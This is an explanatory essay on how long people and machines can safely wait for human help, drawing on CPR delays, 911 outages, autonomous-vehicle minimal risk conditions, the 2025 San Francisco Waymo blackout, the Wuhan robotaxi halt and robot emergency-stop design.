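*What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) repeats the most often cited figure, a 10 per cent loss of survival for every minute without CPR. Resuscitation guidelines have commonly put the loss at 7 to 10 per cent a minute without bystander CPR and 3 to 4 per cent with it. The King County rate with compressions under way, 3.2 points, fits the guidelines, but the rate without them, 5.5 points, is below their range of 7 to 10.

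The commonly cited figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the chance of survival falls by 10 percentage points a minute, in which case a patient who starts at 67 per cent has no chance left after seven minutes, or that it falls by a tenth of whatever remains, in which case about a third of the original chance is left after ten minutes.

More recent data suggest a gentler decline. *Left-sided valvular heart disease and survival in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a nationwide registry study, reports that among patients without a narrowed aortic valve, the heart started beating again in 40.1 per cent of cases when CPR began within three minutes and in 20 per cent when it began after 19 to 20 minutes, a loss of little more than one percentage point a minute. A restored heartbeat is a weaker outcome than survival, since many of these patients die later, but the result makes a straight-line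 decline to zero at 12 minutes hard to believe.

The benefit of bystander CPR seems to grow with the ambulance's delay. *Prehospital Predictors of Survival in Patients with Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites research that associated it with 2.3 times the 30-day survival when the ambulance took five minutes and 3 times when it took ten. The King County formula gives a similar ratio at ten minutes but a lower one at five. If compressions start at once and all other care waits for the crew, it predicts 35 per cent survival at ten minutes, compared with 12 per cent if compressions wait too, a ratio of 2.9. At five minutes, the figures are 51 and 39.5 per cent, a ratio of 1.3.

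None of these studies randomly assigned patients to early or late CPR, which would be unethical. Patients who get early compressions are also more likely to collapse in front of someone, and they may be younger or have a rhythm that responds to a shock. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest*, a cohort study, found that 17.5 per cent of patients with bystander CPR survived for 30 days, against 5 per cent of those without. Their odds of survival were about four times as high, but only about 2.4 times as high after the researchers adjusted for the patient, the type of arrest and the ambulance's response time, so much of the raw difference came from something other than the compressions.

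Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded factors. The time of collapse is often a frightened witness's estimate, and a long delay may reflect a remote home or a bystander too frail to help. *The association between the type of bystander and survival*, which covers 89,861 arrests in France, found that relatives made up 69 per cent of bystanders. They started CPR less often than other bystanders, and their patients went longer without it and survived less often. The relatives' slower response may explain part of the survival gap, but arrests at home probably differ from arrests in the street in many other ways. The 11 points in the table are best read as a rough estimate of the harm, not as a prediction of how many patients a faster call centre would save.

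### When the caller needs the call-taker to begin

The first row of the table assumes a caller who starts compressions unaided, and such callers may be a minority. Farquharson and colleagues collected 200 recordings of Scottish ambulance calls from 2019 and 2020 in which a call-handler coached a layperson through CPR. They discarded 35 others, including 14 (about 6 per cent of all 235) because CPR was already under way. This estimate is crude because the sample was drawn for another purpose, but it suggests that most of these callers had not begun CPR before the call-handler told them how.

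With coaching, 94 per cent of patients in the 200 calls eventually received CPR, but the median time from recognition of the cardiac arrest to the first compression was 151 seconds, and a quarter of cases took longer than 223 seconds. Two steps account for much of this time. Callers took a median of 40 seconds to follow the instruction to get the patient flat on the floor, and 50 seconds to follow the instruction to start CPR. In the slowest cases, the first step took more than 11 minutes and the second more than 7.

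Callers who worried that the patient was too heavy took a median of 136 seconds to lay the patient flat, compared with 33 seconds for other callers. Those who said they did not know how to do CPR took 127 seconds to begin it, compared with 49 for the others, and those who feared doing harm took 110, compared with 51.

These times exclude any hold and the time the call-handler needed to recognise the arrest. A two-minute hold would delay the typical first compression from 151 seconds to 271, before counting recognition. Recognition took up most of the delay in the 481 recorded calls reviewed in *Acceptability of telephone-cardiopulmonary resuscitation (T-CPR) practice in a resource-limited country*. Call-takers needed an average of almost five minutes to recognise that the patient required CPR, and compressions began after just over six. More than 95 per cent of the callers started when told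 to, so faster recognition would have helped more than persuasion.

Someone who already knows what to do may start sooner without a coach. *A randomized controlled simulation trial comparing video-assisted with telephone-assisted and unassisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that unassisted university students began compressions soonest, followed by those coached by video and then those coached by telephone. A faster start does not necessarily mean better CPR, as the trial's discussion notes. Coaching does not guarantee good CPR either. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, a small Spanish pilot with six untrained callers, only a third pressed at an adequate depth and rate.

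An untrained caller on hold can do little for the patient, because the most useful fallback behaviour becomes available only after someone answers. An airline crew, by contrast, already knows the lost-communication procedure when it loses contact with the controller. The premise that T_DL does not depend on the operator needs qualifying here, because a good call-taker improves what the caller can do until the ambulance comes.

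### What callers did when nobody answered

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a software counter at a 911 routing centre in Colorado reached its limit, and the centre stopped delivering calls to 81 call centres, which served more than 11 million people in seven states. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), over 6,600 calls failed during the outage, which lasted up to six hours. The system raised thousands of alarms but classed them as minor. A backup centre in Miami could have taken the calls, and service returned almost at once when staff finally switched to it.

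In Everett, Washington, a woman heard a man pounding on her door at 1:45 a.m. She told Q13 Fox (*Terrifying*, 2014) that he tried the door for about ten minutes, then tore the screen off a window and climbed in. She called 911 at least 37 times. According to The Spokesman-Review, she armed herself with a knife and confronted him, and he ran away. She reached a dispatcher about an hour after her first call.

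The Associated Press (2014) reported that a woman in Tacoma who kept passing out called 911 six or seven times and assumed her phone was broken. She crawled across the floor to another phone and tried about six more times. She was still in hospital five days later.

The FCC concluded that apparently nobody died because of the outage, although its settlement notice lists a heart attack and an overdose among the emergencies that reportedly prompted the failed calls. The number of failed calls overstates the number of emergencies, since one woman made at least 37 of them. The count is also a poor measure of how many people survived in worse condition. Because the calls never reached them, some call centres in northern California did not know they had missed any until FCC staff contacted them.

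A case in Dallas shows how hard it can be to attribute a single death to time on hold. On 11 March 2017, a babysitter called 911 because a six-month-old boy had fallen from a daybed and was barely breathing. Her first call, at 5:55 p.m., lasted 55 seconds, and her second, at 5:57, lasted 8 minutes and 40 seconds, after which she tried again, according to 92.9 NIN's *Dallas Infant Dies After T-Mobile Glitch Refuses to Connect to 911*. She attempted CPR. She had no car, and she said her calls went unanswered for 40 minutes, according to NBC DFW's *Babysitter Speaks About Failed Calls to 911 Before Infant Died*. The boy's mother drove home and took him to hospital, where he received care more than an hour after the first call, but he died.

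The city was dealing with a surge that left more than 400 callers on hold, and with a known fault that it called "ghost calls". The Associated Press (2017) reported that police found no immediate evidence that the fault had caused the death, and CBS News reported that the medical examiner could not determine why the child died. Investigators could establish that the calls had been on hold, but to say that the wait killed him, they would also have needed to know what was wrong with him and whether an ambulance crew could have treated it in time.

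Larger reviews have had the same difficulty. In the Australian state of Victoria, the inspector-general for emergency management identified 40 adverse events at the emergency call service between December 2020 and June 2022, in which 33 patients died. He left it to the coroner to decide whether the events had contributed to the deaths, according to the Bendigo Advertiser's *Vic government sorry again for 000 report*. Accounts also differ on how many deaths were linked to an outage at the telephone company Optus in September 2025. The initial count was four, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, but Chisholm gives three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* and James gives two in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*.

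### Callers compared with machines

A company can install the same fallback behaviour in every car it owns and test it beforehand, but nobody can do that with callers. First-aid training makes callers more likely to know how to do compressions, though the call centre cannot tell which callers have had it. Improvisation also makes the outcome hard to predict. The woman in Everett ended her emergency with an improvised solution that no designer would have specified, and it could easily have gone worse.

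Slow answers can also create more work for operators, because some callers hang up and redial. 13News Now reported that a man in Virginia Beach whose companion needed help heard a recording asking him to stay on the line. He hung up and redialled, and someone answered his third call. She had stopped breathing while he was on hold. In Fort Worth, Texas, an audit found that callers abandoned 23 per cent of calls in June 2021 and that dispatchers tried to ring such callers back twice, according to NBC DFW. Each attempt takes time from someone else in the queue, and it may fail, as it did in Dallas. One incident can also produce many calls. CBS News' *Ma Kaing's murder highlights Denver 911 problems* reports that all seven people who called 911 after a shooting in Denver went on hold, most of them for at least three minutes. A machine that sends one request and waits does not create this extra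 work.

The call-taker also learns how urgent a call is only by answering it. The call centre therefore can't put the most urgent calls first, as it could with requests from robots that included a deadline. NENA's standard allows the same 15 seconds for answering a caller who is safely outside a burning house and one who is beside a person whose heart has stopped.

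## What happens when a robot stops and waits?

A machine on the ground can stop, unlike an airliner in flight. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure what to do and then ask for remote assistance.

Stopping is a sensible default for a self-driving car that needs human help. A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and its software no longer has to predict how people will react to its next move. Stopping also works when most other options don't, since the brakes can hold a car whose cameras have failed. If all goes well, the operator has hours instead of seconds to respond, so one operator can look after many cars.

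The reasoning assumes that the stopped machine is stable, meaning that it will not roll away, catch fire or lose its lights. It also assumes that the machine can stay where it is for the whole wait without causing harm. Engineers can test a car's stability before it leaves the depot, but they cannot test its stopping place in the same way, because it may have to stop anywhere on its route. Conditions there can also change during the wait, for example if a fire engine needs a lane that nobody needed ten minutes earlier.

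### The minimal risk condition

Such a stop should end in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Either a human or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition.

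Level 3 and level 4 differ in who must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. At level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over, and the system only has to keep driving for several seconds after it asks. At level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever one is necessary. A car that can do this on only some of the roads it was designed for is still at level 3. A company that has dozens of cars per operator and claims level 4 is therefore claiming that none of its cars needs a prompt answer to stay safe.

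The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. A note to it allows a level 4 system to stop within its current travel path, pull out of traffic first, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. The definition also mentions only the risk of a crash, so a car that blocked the doors of a fire station might well satisfy it.

A standards shop lists the April 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), as current, but the terminology has begun to change elsewhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The drafting papers for those rules use the term "mitigated risk condition".

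"Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", and the definitions had already weakened in the same way. In January 2020, the British standards body, BSI, first described a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, BSI was defining it as a stopped condition that reduces the risk (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020).

The UN papers give somewhat more detail than J3016 about where a car stops. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from April, holds that every automated system must aim to stop in a safe location after it leaves the conditions it was designed for. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the car may end up stopped in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), points out that a company need not report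 a car that reaches the minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define "unsafe place".

### Smith's argument for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, thinks the definition should include a minimum requirement. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he distinguishes two conditions that the standard treats as one. The attainable condition is the best state a driving system can reach with its remaining abilities. The expected condition is the state a working system ought to reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle.

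Weak software lowers the attainable condition but doesn't change the expected one. Smith would set the expected condition at a stop outside any active lane, unless the road or the vehicle's other parts make that impossible. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a car that stops in its lane with its flashers on has met that expectation. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors and it stops in its lane because it can no longer detect the shoulder, it has fallen short, since it could still roll and the shoulder was free. Smith accepts that some failures of this kind are inevitable and perhaps tolerable, but he objects to a definition that doesn't count them as failures.

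His main reason is that defining the minimal risk condition as whatever state a given system can achieve in the circumstances would leave no systems at level 3. Every system that manages to stop would have achieved the condition, and a system that achieves it without human help is level 4 by definition. Yet the textbook example of level 3 is a system that stops the car when its driver fails to respond but does not reliably get the car to the shoulder.

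Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the San Francisco blackout, applies the test to cars that wait for a remote assistant. A system that keeps moving safely during the wait, or reaches a minimal risk condition, belongs at level 4. One that simply pauses in an active lane, as a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith had already made this distinction before the blackout, when he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited.

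This greatly affects staffing, because a level 3 system needs a human who can take over in time. If Waymo's cars were at level 3, their safety would depend partly on the company's remote assistants, and Waymo would have to show that an answer arrives before the response deadline. J3016 describes remote assistance as help with continuing a trip, so by that description a slow assistant only delays the trip.

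Waymo could answer that J3016, as written, allows a stop in the travel path, or that a car waiting for confirmation at a junction has not given up its trip, so the minimal risk condition does not yet apply. The second reply seems right about the text, but it exposes a gap, because a car can wait in a lane for twenty minutes while officially neither continuing its trip nor having ended it. Smith's comparison with a human driver closes this gap in most cases, though applying it takes some judgement. A human driver also stops at a dark traffic light, and may stay there for a while in a gridlocked city, but would not stay there because a colleague had not answered the phone.

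Smith concedes that in practice nobody can clearly separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. This matters less for the blackout, when the cars' hardware was working and the road was crowded but open.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, later asked what had happened to the driverless cars. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing dated 30 January that 829 of its vehicles had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

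Waymo designs its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and it waits at the junction until someone replies. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new, and it worked in smaller outages.

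It also worked for most of that afternoon. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and for hours the cars drove through those junctions without notable trouble. Waymo began to call vehicles back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to reply, and some of the waiting cars stood at dark junctions on streets that were already disorderly. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

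Each car behaved as its designers intended, and each request was reasonable on its own, but the arrangement made no allowance for a single cause that would make hundreds of cars send the same request within an hour. Koopman called this an "operational management failure", as opposed to a fault in the cars' software, and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. That would have meant acting at about five o'clock, so he was criticizing a delay of roughly 55 minutes. Suspending service also doesn't clear a backlog at once, since a car on its way to the depot may still have to cross dark junctions.

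Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith considered other causes. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account of a spike in requests and a backlog is consistent with a staff shortage, but it doesn't show whether poor sorting contributed. The company later told city supervisors that it was creating a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that its sorting could have been better.

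The caution that caused all this can be defended, because a car that crosses a dark junction at the wrong moment can kill someone, whereas one that waits delays other people by some minutes. Waymo counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that Saturday. Waiting looks like the better choice as long as the wait is short and few cars are waiting, but by early evening the waits were long and many cars were stopped.

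### What the commission counts

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles.

The term comes from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A stop counts if the vehicle halts completely, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays there for longer than a threshold. Outside assistance includes help from a remote assistant and a push from a firefighter. The threshold is 30 seconds for fleet-wide averages and two minutes for reports on individual incidents. The stop is timed from when the vehicle halts, even for an ordinary reason such as a red light, until it moves again.

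The commission chose this definition from among several candidates, and the blackout shows how much hung on the choice.

| What companies would report | Who suggested it | Number for the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Every minimal risk condition | The commission's staff | Not published |
| Every call for remote assistance | San Francisco | Not published |
| Stops of two minutes or more that need outside help | The commission, in its decision | 1,593 |
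| Manual retrievals only | Cruise, Waymo and Zoox | About 63 |

If the companies had prevailed, the official record of that evening would have contained about 60 events, including several for cars parked out of the way of traffic. A count of retrievals leaves out nearly all the waiting, because a car that waits at a junction for half an hour and then gets an answer doesn't need to be retrieved.

Waymo's figure of 1,593 counts long stops, not vehicles. There were 829 vehicles in the area, so the average was almost two long stops per vehicle, and some cars must have had more than one. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) instead refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 that stalled.

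Waymo adds that not all the stops involved dark signals. Some involved congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine hold-ups such as a crowded merge. This is plausible, but it seems to conflict with the commission's definition, which excludes a car that is merely yielding to traffic. Such stops were probably counted because, as Waymo says, nobody can always be sure without an expert's review of each stop that the car needed the help it received. The count may therefore include cars that would have moved anyway.

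Other features of the metric make the evening look milder. The total of 1,593 leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, such as a car blocking a junction for 110 seconds, and counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. The stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing vehicles, counting two minutes for each. SFCTA reports that when supervisors asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo's representatives declined to say.

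The share of crossings that went wrong is equally hard to determine. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. The true rate must be lower, given Waymo's caveat. A car that waited ten minutes for permission and then crossed safely may also be counted in both totals.

The commission does ask for the facts that would show how much harm a stop did. For each incident, a company must report whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bicycle lane, a crosswalk, an intersection, a transit vehicle or the exit of a fire station, and whether it stopped within 7.5 feet of a railway. Waymo voluntarily released the total number of stops during the blackout but expressly maintained its claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential, so the public knows very little about where the cars stopped.

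### Where the harm fell

Passengers seem to have had few problems. Waymo tells riders in a stranded car to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may get out if they think it best, and its support staff call them. The stranded cars mostly caused problems for people who had not booked a ride.

Fortune describes videos in which some robotaxis put on their hazard lights and stopped before the junction, while others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat, and the driver who picked him up had to weave between them. The robotaxis' share of the evening's gridlock is unknown. Waymo mostly blames the dark traffic signals, which would have snarled traffic even without driverless cars.

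The harm to emergency crews is better documented. SFCTA's account of a hearing on 2 March 2026 lists at least three vehicles that directly hindered them. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo declines to speculate about the responders' experience and mentions two cars that they had to move by hand. Both accounts can be true, because a car can delay a crew even if the crew doesn't have to move it.

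Those crews also had to wait on the phone. Firefighters can call Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car, but a deputy chief told the hearing that they cannot always get through and that the operator sometimes cannot move it. KQED reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's line for first responders. People calling 911 may have been waiting for that dispatcher in the meantime. A 2024 California law gave companies until July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

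The response deadline, T_DL, is defined by the safety of the situation, which includes an ambulance stuck behind the car. If only the car and its passengers counted, the deadline had not passed, because the car was intact and the passengers were unhurt. But the blocked crew's deadline can be far shorter than the car's, and the car has no way to detect it. This can happen without a blackout. On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

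Robotaxis also blocked one another. Smith noticed this in the pictures from San Francisco and says he has experienced it himself. An operator may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as a separate case. A car stuck behind another may also send its own requests.

Such a jam also shortens the time each car can wait. Suppose a junction can absorb ten car-minutes of obstruction before the queue of traffic reaches the junction behind it. One stopped car can then wait ten minutes, but five can wait only two minutes each. The earlier claim that an operator's workload does not affect T_DL is therefore too simple for cars that stop in shared streets. When operators fall behind, unanswered requests leave more cars standing in the same place, which shortens every car's deadline.

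### Wuhan and the ring road

Three months later, passengers bore a larger share of the harm when robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, halted across Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops starting at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer cited by GDN Online said at least 100 vehicles were affected.

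Some of the robotaxis stopped on ring roads, where traffic moves fast. At around 10:40 p.m., a passenger named Lu told City News Service that he had been stuck on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while trucks rushed past on both sides of his car (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). His video showed that his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen were repeatedly disconnected. The doors opened, but The Republic reports that some people were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on either side.

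Police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

When a car stops in a fast lane rather than at a city junction, the obstruction matters less than the chance that an approaching driver fails to notice the car. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that 20 vehicles a minute approach in the lane and one driver in 10,000 reacts too late. The chance that somebody has hit the car is then 0.4 per cent after two minutes and about 21 per cent after two hours. If the company accepted a chance of one per cent, the car could wait for about five minutes.

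Faster remote assistants might not have helped in Wuhan. If the failure was in something all the cars shared, the operators may have been unable to move them, and the useful response would have been to close the lane and fetch the passengers. The police sent officers, who worked alongside Baidu's staff. But the minimal risk condition is supposed to cover system failures like this one, and here it left people sitting among moving trucks.

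### A delivery robot on the rails

On 15 January 2026 a Brightline train destroyed a food delivery robot at a crossing in Miami. A bystander, Guillermo Dapelo, filmed the robot standing still as the train approached. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) cites his estimate that it had been there for about 15 minutes.

The robot's owner, Coco Robotics, told FOX Business (*SEE IT*, 2026) that a rare hardware failure occurred while the robot was crossing the tracks. The robot was not making a delivery at the time. The company also said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. According to Dapelo, quoted in Futurism's *On the Rails*, a nearby courier had contacted Coco to tell it where the robot was.

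Nobody was hurt. In a letter to the National Transportation Safety Board, the Florida congressman Patronis (2026) attributed this to the robot's small size and said he could imagine a far more severe collision. A heavier machine that had the same fault and waited as long in the same spot might have endangered the people on the train.

Once stopped, the robot was stable and did not roll or burn. It could probably have stood all night on the pavement a few metres away, but on the rails it had to move before the next train arrived.

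The 15-minute wait is the hardest detail to reconcile with the claim that response delay sets the limit. It is longer than most of the response times the ship researchers allow, even for an operator who is asleep. The duration comes from one witness, and Coco has not published a log of what its staff knew or did. But if the company's account is right, the robot's hardware had failed, and a pilot could have answered within seconds and still been unable to drive it. A robot in that state needs physical help, so the response delay lasts until somebody walks onto the crossing and lifts it off, or until the railway stops the train.

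## What happens when a robot keeps moving, or cannot safely stop?

Many machines that need help keep working on the problem, travel to a safer place before stopping, or cannot cut the power to their motors without falling over. Each behaviour has its own deadline. A fallback movement can itself injure someone, as a robotaxi's did in San Francisco in October 2023.

### Working on the problem while the request is open

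According to Waymo, its cars start each request for remote assistance and may use or reject the advice they get. The company wrote in a 2024 description of the service that a car keeps using the information it has, both while it waits and after the answer arrives. A car may therefore stop needing help before anyone replies. For example, if a delivery van blocking the lane drives off, the car can continue without an answer.

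If a car keeps moving while it waits, the assistant must respond before the car reaches the point where it needs the answer, as with the delivery robot 45 metres from its crossing. This deadline no longer applies if the car solves the problem on the way. But the car sent the request because its software was unsure, and the software can still be wrong after it becomes confident. The assistant's answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 67 metres in the 15 seconds an assistant might spend on the scene, which is a good reason to let the car reject advice.

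Robots that run on learned policies are harder to supervise. A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements. Nobody wrote its steps, so it has no natural point to pause and ask for help. Engineers have to add a monitor that predicts failure, then decide what the robot does between the monitor's alarm and a person's response.

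The simplest choice is to let the robot keep moving while it waits for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a program that repeatedly decides whether an exploring robot should continue alone or call a person. The training data came from 134 simulated runs through tunnel-like terrain, in which human guidance consisted of waypoints for the robot to follow. The robot can keep exploring after an alert. If no help comes, the program loses a point for an unnecessary alert if the robot makes progress anyway, and gains a point if the robot stays stuck. If help leads to newly explored ground, the program gains 6 to 11 points, depending on how much.

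Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and in a study with real users, the trained program made exploration more efficient and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. One of the simpler rules they compared it with raises a "stuck" alert only after the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds. If the situation is getting worse, that delay leaves a human less time to respond. The scoring contains no penalty for damage, so the method suits robots that lose only time when they get stuck, while a robot sliding towards a drop would need a different score.

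A robot can also retry before handing over. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a second model watches a robot's policy and rewords its instruction when the task stalls, for example by telling it to pick up "the green-handled peeler". The policy keeps acting in the meantime. The second model may take over for a limited time after the robot has physically failed twice on the same step, such as by missing two grasps, or sooner if it drops an object or moves unsafely. A company could use the same rule to decide when to call a human, counting failed attempts instead of seconds. The right limit depends on the object. Two missed grasps are harmless with a peeler, but the limit should be lower for a pan of hot oil because a single miss could burn someone.

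The robot in *Assistron* (2026) hands over earlier, before the delicate part of the task. It reaches towards an object by itself, then suspends its own gripper commands and gives the user control. This works well when the user is already holding the joystick. If the user were a remote operator with a queue, the arm would have to hold its position over the object until the operator was free.

A robot should sometimes abandon its task. If its camera keeps sending an old image, for example, the policy controlling the robot cannot detect whether its movements are working. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard that compares the camera images with the robot's movements and starts a limited safe-failure procedure when the images appear unreliable. In tests with frozen images, the safeguard started the procedure in time in every trial.

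For a robot that keeps acting, the response deadline, T_DL, is at most the time between the alarm and the failure, so an earlier alarm gives the operator more time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains its monitor on the part of each recording just before a failure. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitor improved early detection by up to 30 per cent over the best learned alternative. It also predicts what kind of failure is coming, which could save the operator some time in understanding the scene.

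The monitor also has a delay. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that queries a large vision-language model without making the robot wait for each verdict. If a verdict takes three seconds and the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second, the arm will have moved 60 centimetres by the time the warning arrives.

### Moving to a safer place

A damaged vehicle can often still drive, but only briefly or poorly. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, ranked what its cars should do after a malfunction and published the ranking as part of an investigation into its 2023 crash (Cruise, 2024).

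| Condition of the car | What it does |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at a safe place beside the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
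| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

While it waits for a human, a moving car must reach a safe place before its damaged system fails. Once it has parked, how soon the human must respond depends on where it stopped. The most badly damaged cars stop in the worst places, so they are likely to need the fastest response.

Driverless trucks on motorways face the same problem at higher speed. A truck travelling at 65 miles per hour, two kilometres from the next clear shoulder, needs working brakes, steering and sensors for about 70 seconds. If it slows to 45 miles per hour, it needs them for 100 seconds, while faster traffic comes up behind it. American rules also require a truck driver to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes of stopping. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this, so in 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the regulator to accept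 flashing beacons on the cab instead.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When the system needs the person in the driver's seat to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin its own stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

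The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. Amendments that came into force in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and added provisions on lane changes and the stopping manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

| Speed | Distance in the 10 seconds | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s, 35 m | 14 s, about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9 s, 163 m | 19 s, about 525 m |

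At the higher limit, a car whose driver has fallen asleep travels more than two and a half times as far before it stops as at the lower limit. When a handover is predictable, for instance where the motorway ends, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 kilometres per hour, it must issue the demand at least 525 metres before that point.

Ten seconds is reasonable for a driver who is already in the seat. A remote operator who must leave another task may need up to 120 seconds, according to the estimate for ship control rooms, and the car would travel more than four kilometres in that time. The 10 seconds is also not a true T_DL, because under the exception for severe failures the car does not have to keep driving that long.

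A drone that loses its radio link can't pull over like a car, so most drones follow a preset plan. Many consumer drones climb to a chosen height, fly back to where they took off and land. They can do this without a human's reply, so the battery determines how long they can wait before starting back. Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres from home, flies at 10 metres per second and has 12 minutes of charge left. The return takes 5 minutes, so it can hover for 7 minutes while it waits for the link to come back. If a headwind halves its speed over the ground, the return takes 10 minutes and it can hover for only 2. A careful designer would subtract a reserve for landing from both hover times.

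In controlled airspace, a drone can set its transponder to code 7400 to alert controllers that it has lost its link to its operators. The preset plan for a lost link can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from flying its route home. It entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

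### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Factory safety often depends on a button that stops the machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column shows how each one applies to a robot standing on two legs.

| Category | How the machine stops | A standing robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power to its motors immediately | Collapses or topples |
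| 1 | Its motors bring it to a controlled stop, then it loses power | Can kneel or sit first, if its controller works |
| 2 | Its motors bring it to a controlled stop and keep their power | Keeps standing while its battery and controller last |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For an arm bolted to the floor, category 0 is usually safe, because brakes lock the joints when the motors lose power. A legged robot needs its motors to balance, so it would fall even with its joints locked.

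A humanoid robot can fall quickly. Suppose it weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. If its legs went completely slack, its centre of mass would hit the floor in just over 0.4 seconds. If its joints locked while it was leaning one centimetre off balance, it would topple in about 1.7 seconds. Either fall would release about 620 joules, the same as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling more than six metres.

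No remote operator can respond in that time. T_DL is effectively zero once the power is off, so the robot has to do its waiting before then. A robot that waits standing up must start to sit down a few seconds before its battery runs low, and a controller fault would end the wait at once. A robot that sits down when it asks for help may be able to wait for hours, though it might block a corridor.

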